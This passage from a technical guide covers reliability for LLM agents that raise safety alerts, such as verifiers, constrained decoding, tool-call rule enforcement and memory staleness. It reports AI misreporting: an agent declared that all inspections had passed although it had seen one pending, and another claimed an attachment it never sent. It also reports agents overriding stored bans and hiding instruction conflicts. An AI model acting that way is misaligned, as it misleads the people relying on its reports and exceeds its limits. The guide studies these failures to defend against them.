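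A second model can help detect some errors that sampling misses. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used a second model's internal activity, the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Detecting failures while the agent runs

A check can run before the agent has finished. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained a small model to decide after every step whether to continue or raise an alarm, and that model outperformed much larger commercial models at this task.

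Ordinary code can do some of the same work. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested agents that had to gather figures through tools and report a total. One piece of code recalculated the total from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Dubey compared these checks with a statistical monitor, which learns what healthy runs look like and flags unusual ones.

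| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures from these runs, so a further 120 runs provided a fairer test. The two checks together caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases.

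This is strong evidence for code checks, although the task suited them because the correct total could be calculated from the tool results. Even on this task, the checks raised no false flags in 127 healthy runs, but their true false-flag rate could still be almost 3%, which is too high to let them veto alerts in the boiler room.

Numbers in free text are harder to check. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Code works better when it can read the relevant state directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that inspected the application matched human judgments on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model judge that used screenshots matched them on 95. An alerting agent should therefore put each reading in its own field, with the sensor's name, unit and time.

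The judge and the monitor in Dubey's study missed different kinds of failure. On the same set of runs, the judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted data. However, the monitor needed new training data for each setting. When it was moved to another model without new data, it flagged 75% of healthy runs.

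Dubey also used the code checks to trigger a retry instead of a veto. Returning a failed run to its last fact-gathering step and trying again fixed 16% of 55 failures, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. This raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% without making any correct run worse. In the boiler room, telling the agent that no tool result supports the ventilation status would prompt it to query again or write "unknown".

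### When a check adds information

A check adds information if it flags bad drafts more often than good ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much, as it does for the sensors. In the GauntletScore test, Model A flagged 66.6% of unsupported claims and 10.9% of supported ones, a ratio of about 6. If 10% of claims are unsupported, a flag from Model A raises the chance that a claim is unsupported to 40%. If a second, equally good checker errs independently and also flags the claim, the chance rises to about 80%. If the second checker always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 40%. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had a ratio of 1 on faults that left no trace in the reply, so its flags gave no information about those faults.

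Verifiers have performed best when they had access to the relevant facts and a narrow question to answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook. A judge that could read the tool calls found no attachment. The weak results come mostly from having a similar model recheck the same text.

When the deciding fact is missing from that text, the checker has to fetch it. For this reason, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for judges that can inspect files, databases and live systems. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge confidently accepted the claim that Chad's flag is solid green, then rejected it after a web search indicated that the solid green flag was Libya's former flag. Some errors remained after the search because the results were irrelevant or insufficient,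 or because the judge misread them.

The site has to decide in advance which claims each check can settle, because models judge this poorly. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which of a credit agent's rules an automatic verifier could check, and every model said it could check more than it actually could. The result rests mainly on 24 rules, so it is better evidence that models overestimate what a verifier can check than of how much they do.

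A reading from a separate instrument in the same spot would settle the matter for sensor B. Getting one takes time, and someone may have to enter the room with a portable meter. With sensor A at 180 ppm, the agent should send the alert first and can use the new reading to correct the explanation afterwards.

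## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a required format as the model generates its output. In the boiler room, it can ensure that every finished alert has a level from the site's list, but not that the model picks the right one.

### How the mask works

A program called a grammar engine turns the operator's schema into a parser, which tracks how much of the form the output has completed and what may come next. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that most engines share:

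1. The engine updates the parser with the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token, as usual.
4. The software discards the blocked tokens and samples from the rest.
5. It adds the chosen token to the output and repeats, until the model produces the token that ends the output.

After the opening quotation mark of the level field, the mask allows only tokens that can begin "none", "caution" or "evacuate". If the model generates "ev", the tokens that follow must complete "evacuate". The mask blocks the end token until the form is complete.

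Discarding tokens leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1, so the software scales them back up, a step called renormalisation. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is blocked.

Unlike an instruction, a mask sets the probability of an unwanted token to exactly zero, so no model can output that token at any temperature.

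### What a valid output guarantees

Every completed output fits the schema if the engine enforces it exactly. In practice, an engine may apply the schema incorrectly, or the model may never complete the output.

Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on them. They distinguish three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its test outputs fit the schema. It has true coverage if it allows every output that fits the schema and blocks all others. Only true coverage supports a guarantee, but no finite number of test outputs can establish it. The best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The closed commercial engines, from OpenAI and Google, usually covered the fewest schemas, but they rarely violated a schema they had accepted. For an alerting agent,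 rejecting a schema is safer than accepting and then violating it, because the operator discovers the problem before anyone relies on the alerts.

A mask also cannot make the model finish before it reaches a token limit. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, tested four models with masks on maths problems and found that 90.8% to 98.0% of outputs fitted the schema. Running out of tokens is a likely cause of the failures. Stormwise lost alerts in much the same way when replies close to its 500-token limit came back without required fields. The remedy is to cap the length of every field, and of the whitespace between fields, so that the longest valid output stays under the limit.

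An alert can match its schema and still be false or contradictory. For example, an alert with level "none", hazard "carbon monoxide leak", evidence "Sensor A reads 95 ppm" and action "continue work" would pass a schema that checks each field separately, even though the level contradicts the hazard and the reading is a week old. The wrong verdicts in Zhang's intrusion study were also well formed.

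A schema also does not ensure that the model completes the task. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, and every masked output was valid. One task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one tool call, so the search alone satisfied it. Llama-3.2-1B requested both under one of the decoding engines, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A mandatory evidence field could also be filled with meaningless text.

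### When the schema leaves out an option

Suppose the model, given two conflicting readings and a failed ventilation query, assigns the probabilities in the middle column below. The site's schema doesn't include "unknown", so the probabilities of the allowed options sum to Z = 0.60, and the software divides each probability by 0.60.

| Level | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
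| unknown | 0.40 | 0 |
| evacuate | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| none | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| check | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The probability of "Evacuate" rises from 0.35 to 0.58 although the agent has no new data about the air. A program that read 0.58 as the model's confidence would overestimate it. The probability of "None", an all-clear, also rises, from 0.15 to 0.25.

At a temperature of 0, the software would pick "unknown" without the mask and "evacuate" with it, which happens to be a safe error. If the probabilities of "evacuate" and "none" were swapped, the same schema would replace "unknown" with "none", which is an all-clear, and nothing in the finished alert would show the change.

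The value of Z does reveal it, so a site that runs its own model could log Z and refer cases with a low value to a person. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between a score based on Z, summed over the whole output, and whether the output was correct. But Z can also be low because the model was about to write "The level is" instead of the bare value, which is unrelated to doubt. When the researchers used the score to choose among five drafts, it did worse than a simple majority vote by 3 to 4 percentage points.

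### Masking step by step and discarding invalid outputs

A mask can give very different results from letting the model write freely and throwing away the invalid outputs, because the mask allows any token that can lead to a valid output, however unlikely it is to do so.

Suppose a message field accepts only "No danger" and "Check ventilation". The model has no ventilation status and would most likely write "No reading available", but the schema doesn't allow it. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Check" a probability of 0.1. Without the constraint, its continuation would be valid 1% of the time after "No" and 90% of the time after "Check". The mask allows both tokens because each can begin a valid message.

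| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Share with a mask | Share if invalid outputs are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| "Check" | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 91% |

The last column comes from multiplying the two probability columns. Without a mask, the model writes "No danger" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Check ventilation" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "No danger" makes up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, of the valid outputs. With a mask, "danger" is the only token allowed after "No", so renormalisation raises its probability from 1% to 100%, and "No danger" appears 90% of the time instead of 0.9%.

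For a whole output y that fits the schema, the probability under a mask is

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

with one Z for each of the T tokens. As Reddy and colleagues point out, this divisor depends on the path that the output takes. It is 0.01 for "No danger" and 0.9 for "Check ventilation". Discarding invalid outputs would divide both by the same number, 0.099.

A site could get the second set of shares by generating complete messages without a mask until one is valid, but in this example that would take about ten attempts on average. Adding "No reading available" to the list is simpler. A developer can find such gaps by running the agent without a mask on test cases and checking what it writes.

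### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether masks make models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that a mask cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because the formula for q(y) divides by the Z values, none of which can be greater than 1.

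The theorem is true, but it gives limited reassurance about alerts because it considers only accuracy. In the example above, suppose the correct message is "Check ventilation". The mask raises its probability from 9% to 10%, as the theorem predicts, but also raises the probability of "No danger" from 0.9% to 90%. The theorem counts "No reading available" and "No danger" as equally wrong, but they have different consequences for a site. Software can detect that the first is invalid and call someone, whereas it will deliver the second because it is valid. If the right answer is "unknown" and the schema leaves it out, the theorem's last condition fails and accuracy drops to zero.

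Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and a second step then extracted the answer with or without a mask. The mask required exactly four letters, so it ruled out many wrong answers.

Three other studies found that masks lowered accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared prompts and masks on maths problems, using models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on short puzzles and calendar requests. It compared asking for JSON, a common structured format, in the prompt with enforcing it through a mask. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose its own wrong answers and try again. The model gave each diagnosis either as free text or as one of five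 error types with a correction.

| Test | Correct without a mask | Correct with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, last letters, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, last letters, Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Chavan, content of 14 tasks, Llama-3.2-1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, hard maths, 7B model, any format accepted | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues, the same, schema required | 40.4% | 43.6% |
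| Ray, puzzles, three models, any format accepted | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray, the same, usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Ray, calendar requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Zhou, questions after retries, Qwen3-8B | 50% | 38% |

Much of the conflict comes from how each study scores a correct answer in the wrong format. Reddy and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost 28 points under a mask when answers in any format counted, but gained 3 under strict scoring, which also required the output to fit the schema. Across all six models, the strict score on the same maths benchmark changed by between −0.4 and +3.4 points. On Ray's puzzles, a loss of nearly 9 points likewise shrank to 1 under strict scoring. The program that controls a siren could not read the badly formatted answers, even though a person could.

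The mask still changes the kind of errors that occur. In Ray's puzzles, it turned most of the malformed outputs into well-formed wrong ones, raising the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. An alerting agent that falls back on a fixed rule when its output is malformed would lose much of the protection of that rule.

Some losses remain even under strict scoring. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.1% on school maths with a formatting prompt and 86.4% with a mask. The schema in that test also covered the steps of the solution, so the mask could alter the reasoning itself, and the result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar loss, which they attribute to the prompt and the format rather than the mask. Four of six models scored 13 to 21 points lower when they reasoned inside a JSON form than when they reasoned freely first.

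The calendar result is harder to explain. All 200 outputs were valid without the mask, so a mask that accepted those same outputs could not have lowered accuracy by 43 points. The validator may have accepted spacing or an order of fields that the engine blocked, or some other setting may have differed; Ray did not isolate the cause. The errors are worrying for anyone who masks numbers, because in 102 of the 104 failures only the length of the meeting was wrong. Once, the model turned a request for 30 minutes into a valid entry for 180.

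Zhou's drop of 12 points is weaker evidence, because it could be due to chance (p = 0.059) and Zhou chose the 100 questions according to how well the free-text version had done on them. The diagnoses are more informative. Under the mask, the model gave formatting as the cause in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, and for 58 questions it got stuck repeating that diagnosis. Some of the formatting diagnoses were correct, since the test rejected "three" when it expected "three centuries". A model filling in a field for the cause of an alarm could default to an easy answer in the same way if the list included "sensor fault" as well as "leak".

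Masks also helped some small models. Ray found that SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate because it was bad at writing JSON unaided. The gains Chavan reported came largely from fixing type errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number. On one receipt, two models went from getting no fields correct to getting them all correct with the mask. None of these comparisons used a frontier model. A model that already follows the format will gain and lose less, since the mask rarely blocks anything.

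### Drafting first and masking later

Both sides recommend similar designs, in which the model reasons freely and the mask applies only to the final structured answer. Reddy and colleagues generated an unmasked draft, added it to the context, and then generated the structured answer with a mask. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to change. Across six models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with an ordinary mask to 43.5% with the draft, counting only outputs that also fitted the schema. For the 7-billion-parameter model, drafting added 13% to the running time on the hard maths problems.

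The second step can corrupt a correct draft. In four models, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, while at most 3.3% of wrong drafts did. An alerting agent that drafts "evacuate" could therefore still send "caution". If the draft ends with an alert level in a fixed place, ordinary code can catch this by comparing the two levels and keeping the more severe one.

### Designing a schema for alerts

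Site operators know much more about a correct alert than its format, and they can build some of that knowledge into the schema. Nguyen and colleagues call such rules validity constraints and found that they produced more consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, than rules about format alone. The gains depend on whether the rule is right and how it affects the model's performance. Reddy and colleagues found that requiring a whole number instead of allowing any text lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths from 49.4% to 45.9%.

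The experiments above covered maths, puzzles and office tasks, so the table below rests on how masks work and not on tests of alerts.

| Rule in the schema | What holds for every completed alert | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every status field accepts "unknown" | The model is never forced to guess | It may write "running" anyway |
| Readings come from a list of current tool results | No invented or week-old reading appears in the field | A stuck sensor's value is on the list |
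| Every claim carries the identifier of a tool result | The source exists | The source may not support the claim |
| Every sensor's result is mandatory | Sensor A's 180 ppm appears | The free text may play it down |
| "None" requires all readings to be below 50 ppm | The level agrees with the readings | The readings may be wrong |

The "unknown" option matters most where a query can fail. Zhu and colleagues' evidence contract used an instruction to request a limitations field, which a schema can make mandatory. The site's software determines what happens after "unknown", and if it only added a line to a log, "unknown" would have the same effect as "none".

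To restrict the model to real readings, the software has to build the schema after the tools return. In the boiler room, the schema would list three records: sensor A at 180 ppm, sensor B at 4 ppm and a failed ventilation query, each with its time. The model can then choose only from this list, so last week's 95 ppm cannot appear in the evidence field. If all three records are mandatory, the model has no choice to make, and the software could insert them itself.

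Preparation time also matters because each check uses a new schema. In Geng and colleagues' tests, an engine called Guidance typically prepared a schema in about 0.01 seconds, while Outlines took 3.5 to 8 seconds. Guidance was also faster than the unconstrained model, at 6 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for one set of schemas, because it fills in text that the schema fully determines.

Requiring a source identifier does not guarantee that the source supports the statement. "Ventilation is running normally (source: sensor B)" satisfies the schema whatever sensor B reported, because the engine checks only that sensor B's result is on the list. A menu of fixed statements avoids this problem if the software offers each statement only when the matching result exists. The model could then select "Ventilation is running" only after a query had returned that status.

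A mask makes the order of the fields more important. Suppose the schema allows the alert level "none" only with readings below 50 ppm, the level comes before the readings, and the model can write any number as a reading. If the model chooses "none" when sensor A reads 180 ppm, the mask blocks 180 and forces the model to write a false, lower reading. Putting the readings first avoids this, because the mask can then block "none" once the output contains 180.

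### Rules on the order of actions

A schema governs a single output, but some safety rules concern what the agent did beforehand, such as checking both sensors before it gives an all-clear. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called AGENT-C that enforces such rules on tool calls. In one of their examples, a shop's agent must confirm who a customer is before it looks up an order. A rule for the boiler room in the same language might be

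before(send_alert(level = x), x == "none", r: read_sensor(id = "A"), output(r) < 50).

The agent may send an alert with the level "none" only if it has already read sensor A and received a value below 50.

AGENT-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, AGENT-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the rules into logical formulas, and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true. If no future sequence of calls could satisfy the rules, AGENT-C rejects the proposed call before it runs. With an open model, it deletes the tokens that caused the rejection and samples again. Commercial providers don't reveal all the token probabilities, so AGENT-C must have their models generate a whole new call. With Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, regenerating whole calls used 600 output tokens per step instead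 of 359, and the agent completed 37% of the tasks instead of 42%.

Kamath and colleagues tested five models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, on 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the user tried to get the agent to break a rule. With AGENT-C, every model followed the rules in every task. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Tasks | Followed the rules, without AGENT-C | Followed the rules, with AGENT-C | Completed within the rules, without | Completed within the rules, with |
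|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Shop, adversarial | 23.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Airline, adversarial | 47.1% | 100% | – | – |

The 100% means that each sequence of tool calls satisfied the written rules. This follows from the design, since no call runs until the solver has approved it, and the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The figure doesn't measure task completion, which ranged from 35% to 80% on ordinary tasks across the five models. It also doesn't cover what the agent writes to the user. If an agent can say "All clear" in an ordinary chat message, a rule about the alert tool won't stop it, so every alert has to go through a tool that the rules cover.

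The guarantee also depends on the rules being right, and the boiler-room rule above has a serious flaw. A "before" rule requires only that some earlier call met the condition. If sensor A read 30 ppm at 13:00 and 180 ppm at 14:05 in the same session, the first reading satisfies the rule and AGENT-C would allow "none". A better rule would look up the latest reading at the moment of the call. AGENT-C allows such lookups, but its guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the underlying data in the meantime. An order database can come close to meeting that assumption, but the gas level in a room can change at any time.

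Rules that require an action are harder to enforce than rules that forbid one. AGENT-C can express the rule that every sensor reading must lead to an alert call, and it will not record a session as safely finished while that call is missing. But it cannot make the model produce the call. If the model stops without making it, the session ends in an error state and no alert goes out, so the site's software has to treat that error as a reason to alert someone.

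## Conversation history and memory

A schema can keep last week's 95 ppm out of the evidence field, but the stored note about sensor A stays in the agent's context and can still affect the alert level it chooses. Past text reaches the context in three forms. The running conversation is the full record of the current session, including earlier readings and the agent's own messages. When that record grows too long, software may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Memory is information the software saves from one session and copies into later ones, such as the note about sensor A.

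An agent needs some history to interpret readings. An oxygen saturation of 90% would be worrying in most people but may be normal for someone with severe lung disease, so an agent that reads home oximeters has to know the patient's baseline. In the boiler room, a note that sensor B is stuck at 4 ppm would stop the agent from treating B's low reading as reassuring.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured both the benefit and the risk of memory in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, 150 tasks that depended on a stored fact, such as booking a user's usual airline. Each task had three options. Without the memory, the models were right 35 to 37% of the time, which is about the guessing rate. With a correct memory, they were right 94 to 100% of the time. When the memory was out of date, they followed it 92 to 100% of the time.

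### What the note does to the decision

Suppose the note leads the agent to raise its assumed false-positive rate for sensor A from 1% to 10%. A high reading from A then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8 instead of 98. Combined with B's low reading, and with independent errors as before, the odds of a leak are

(1 / 999) × 9.8 × 0.0202 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 0.02%. Without the note the figure is 0.2%, and the alert threshold is 0.1%, so the note alone turns an alert into silence. Even an assumed rate of 2% would bring the probability down to about the threshold. The site's 50 ppm rule would still require an alert, but only a model that follows the rule would send one.

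If someone has replaced the sensor since last week, the false-positive rate is 1% again and the agent should alert. The note then causes the agent to miss any real leak that produces this pair of readings. With B stuck at 4 ppm, every leak that A detects produces such a pair.

The note was weak evidence of a fault, since even a working sensor gives a false alarm about every four days. At a 10% false-alarm rate, A would have given about 17 last week. The note was misleading because it left out the other 167 hourly checks that week. Storing "1 false alarm in 168 checks" would have been much safer.

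### Early answers and later information

A model can perform worse when it receives an instruction over several turns, even when nothing in the conversation is out of date. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and maths into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores were 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95% as high as with the original text, so the splitting itself accounted for little of the drop.

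Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' scores in their best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 still left a gap of about 30 points. The models often gave a complete answer too early, made assumptions about the missing facts, and kept relying on that answer after the facts arrived. An agent that reads the note first and concludes that sensor A is faulty could likewise rely on that conclusion when it interprets later readings.

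Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with everything in one message and 59.1 with one piece per turn. A final message restating all the pieces raised the score to 76.6, and repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised it to 65.3. The final message contained the complete instruction, so the model's earlier answers were probably still affecting the result.

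*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the performance loss in multi-turn conversation to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to unreliable models. If this is right, an agent that gets its data from sensors should lose less performance than one that depends on a vague user.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, then varied what changed during the conversation. The simulated user revealed details late, revised them, or switched to a related task, each twice. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

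| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

A new sensor reading most resembles a revised detail, which lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most 4 points. With 50 to 200 problems per column, differences that small could be due to chance. An agent that also answers staff questions or switches between incidents in one conversation is closer to the conditions in the last two rows.

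*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models' answers to real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on a later one, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3 by the second follow-up. The follow-ups were different questions, so some of the drop may be because they were harder.

### Errors that lead to more errors

If an agent is right on 99% of its checks and its errors are independent, the chance of a record without errors falls to 50% after

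ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 checks,

or just under three days at one check an hour. In a single long conversation the errors may not be independent, because each one stays in the context.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word per turn. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so they could handle the length, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a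 model to continue text with whatever is most probable, and after a record full of mistakes that is probably another mistake.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But reasoning does not always protect a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the earlier turns of conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial maths, and Gemini's maths got worse even though it was reasoning. In these conversations the user asked the same question again, so the model could repeat its earlier answer, whereas each turn of the running-total task needed a new one. An agent that checks the same sensor every hour combines the two situations, because the question is the same but the reading is new.

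Planted errors also made the models' answers less varied. After ten turns containing the same wrong answer to a four-choice question, seven smaller models repeated that answer in 75 to 99% of their mistakes, compared with 33% by chance. Five of the seven gave the same answer in almost every sample. A check that looks for disagreement between repeated drafts would therefore detect few of these errors.

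### Lines lost in a long context

A model may overlook an important message in a long conversation history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists studies in which accuracy fell when the input grew, when the relevant passage changed position, or when researchers added irrelevant sentences or even blank space. Laban and colleagues found that models adjusted their answers mostly to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in between. If a technician reports at 10:00 that sensor A is new, the message may have little effect on a decision at 16:00.

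*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieving relevant text improved answers, but every retrieval method tested still did worse over several turns than when given a complete question.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction shortens the record but forces an early decision about what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) gives the general argument. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because a summary discards information, two different histories can have the same one:

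C(H₁) = C(H₂).

The summary "Sensor A gave a false alarm" fits both a history in which the sensor is still on the wall and one in which a technician replaced it. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell whether the sensor was replaced.

A summary also changes the wording. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that restating the agent's situation can alter what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. For example, "Sensor A may be faulty, but nobody has tested it" can become "Sensor A is faulty", which omits both the doubt and the reason for it.

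*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following a specific entry in its summary. After compaction, the agent could not distinguish tool results from the summarising model's inferences.

An agent may repeat an error from a summary even after checking the source. In a simulated case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, by Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), an agent received a summary stating that a building had passed all its inspections. It opened the original records, which listed the fire-safety inspection as pending. The user pressed it to keep going, and two turns later the agent declared that every inspection had passed and moved the permit to final closeout.

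### Memories that no longer hold

Many memory systems retrieve the entries most similar to a question, so they don't favor new values over old ones. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and asked for the current version. For 53% of 468 questions, the top result was out of date.

Sorting the closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but usually left the old version beside it. One of the two models given the sorted results answered less accurately than it had without sorting. In another comparison, two methods returned the same top result for every question and differed only in the entries below it. When the entries had no visible dates, removing the old versions made the two models 29.5 and 65.6 points more accurate.

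A visible date can mislead too. In a second set of tasks, Hu and Ramachandran gave models a current official value and an outdated note. The three larger models always ignored a plain note. When the researchers made the note look more current and credible, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest 63% of the time. A false date just one day newer than the official value sharply increased how often models followed the note. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may explain why false ones affected them more. Software could accidentally cause this error by stamping last week's 95 ppm with the time it copied the note into the context.

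New information can invalidate a memory without referring to it. "Technician replaced sensor A on Tuesday" does not mention the false alarm, but it makes the note irrelevant. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference in 400 everyday scenarios and found that models struggled to recognize when one change invalidated related memories. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2%.

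### Hallucinations inside memory systems

A memory may already be false when it is first stored. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) simulated long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, and labelled almost 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. They tested whether commercial and open systems captured the facts, updated them, and supported correct answers to 3,467 questions. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers.

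| System | Facts captured | Stored entries that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 62% | 67% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 26% | 53% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 16% | 54% | 22% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% | 55% | 22% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 5% | 35% | 30% |

The remaining questions went unanswered because the relevant memory was missing. Most failed updates were omissions, often because the system had never stored the original fact. When the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant text, Mem0 captured only 3% of the facts. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so an independent test of the ranking would be useful.

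In the test, the simulated assistant sometimes mentioned a false detail that the user never confirmed. MemOS stored 55% of these details as memories. An alerting agent with such a memory system could guess that sensor A is faulty, save the guess, and read it back the next day as a fact.

### When memory conflicts with written procedure

Many agents also load skills, which are files containing a developer's procedure for a task. The boiler room's skill might require an alert at 50 ppm, while a stored preference asks the agent not to send alerts based on sensor A alone. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open models on 52 scenarios, each with one such contradiction between a skill and a stored preference, in a total of 1,383 runs. In most scenarios, ordinary code determined from the agent's tool call which of the two it had followed.

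The table gives the share of decided runs that followed the skill instead of the memory:

| Conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52% | 81% | 88% |
| Facts, skill placed nearer the request | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Steps to follow | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| Output format | 39% | 32% | 87% |
| Permission to act | 77% | 97% | 28% |
| Permission to act, told to put the skill first | 92% | 97% | 90% |

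The models did not consistently follow either the skill or memory, and the order of the text affected which one they followed. An instruction to give skills absolute precedence usually made the two larger models follow the skill more often, though they still followed memory in up to 17% of runs. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B followed the skill slightly less often on facts and steps, but the difference could be due to chance.

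The instruction also had a dangerous side effect. In the permission scenarios, the memory contained a ban on an action, such as migrating a database without approval, and the skill required that action. GPT-OSS-20B usually followed the ban until it was instructed to put skills first. A site that adds the same instruction to stop old notes from suppressing alerts could also cause its agent to ignore a stored ban on restarting the boiler.

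Users would rarely have learned of the conflict. In 89% of all runs the model disclosed nothing about it, and 98.8% of the runs that ended in a tool call included no text at all. Pandey's classifier looked for particular phrases, so it may have missed some disclosures in runs that did include text. Because tool calls usually came without text, a tool that sends alerts needs a field where the model can report conflicting instructions.

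### Which remedies have evidence

Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on facts, sums and office tasks.

| Remedy | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
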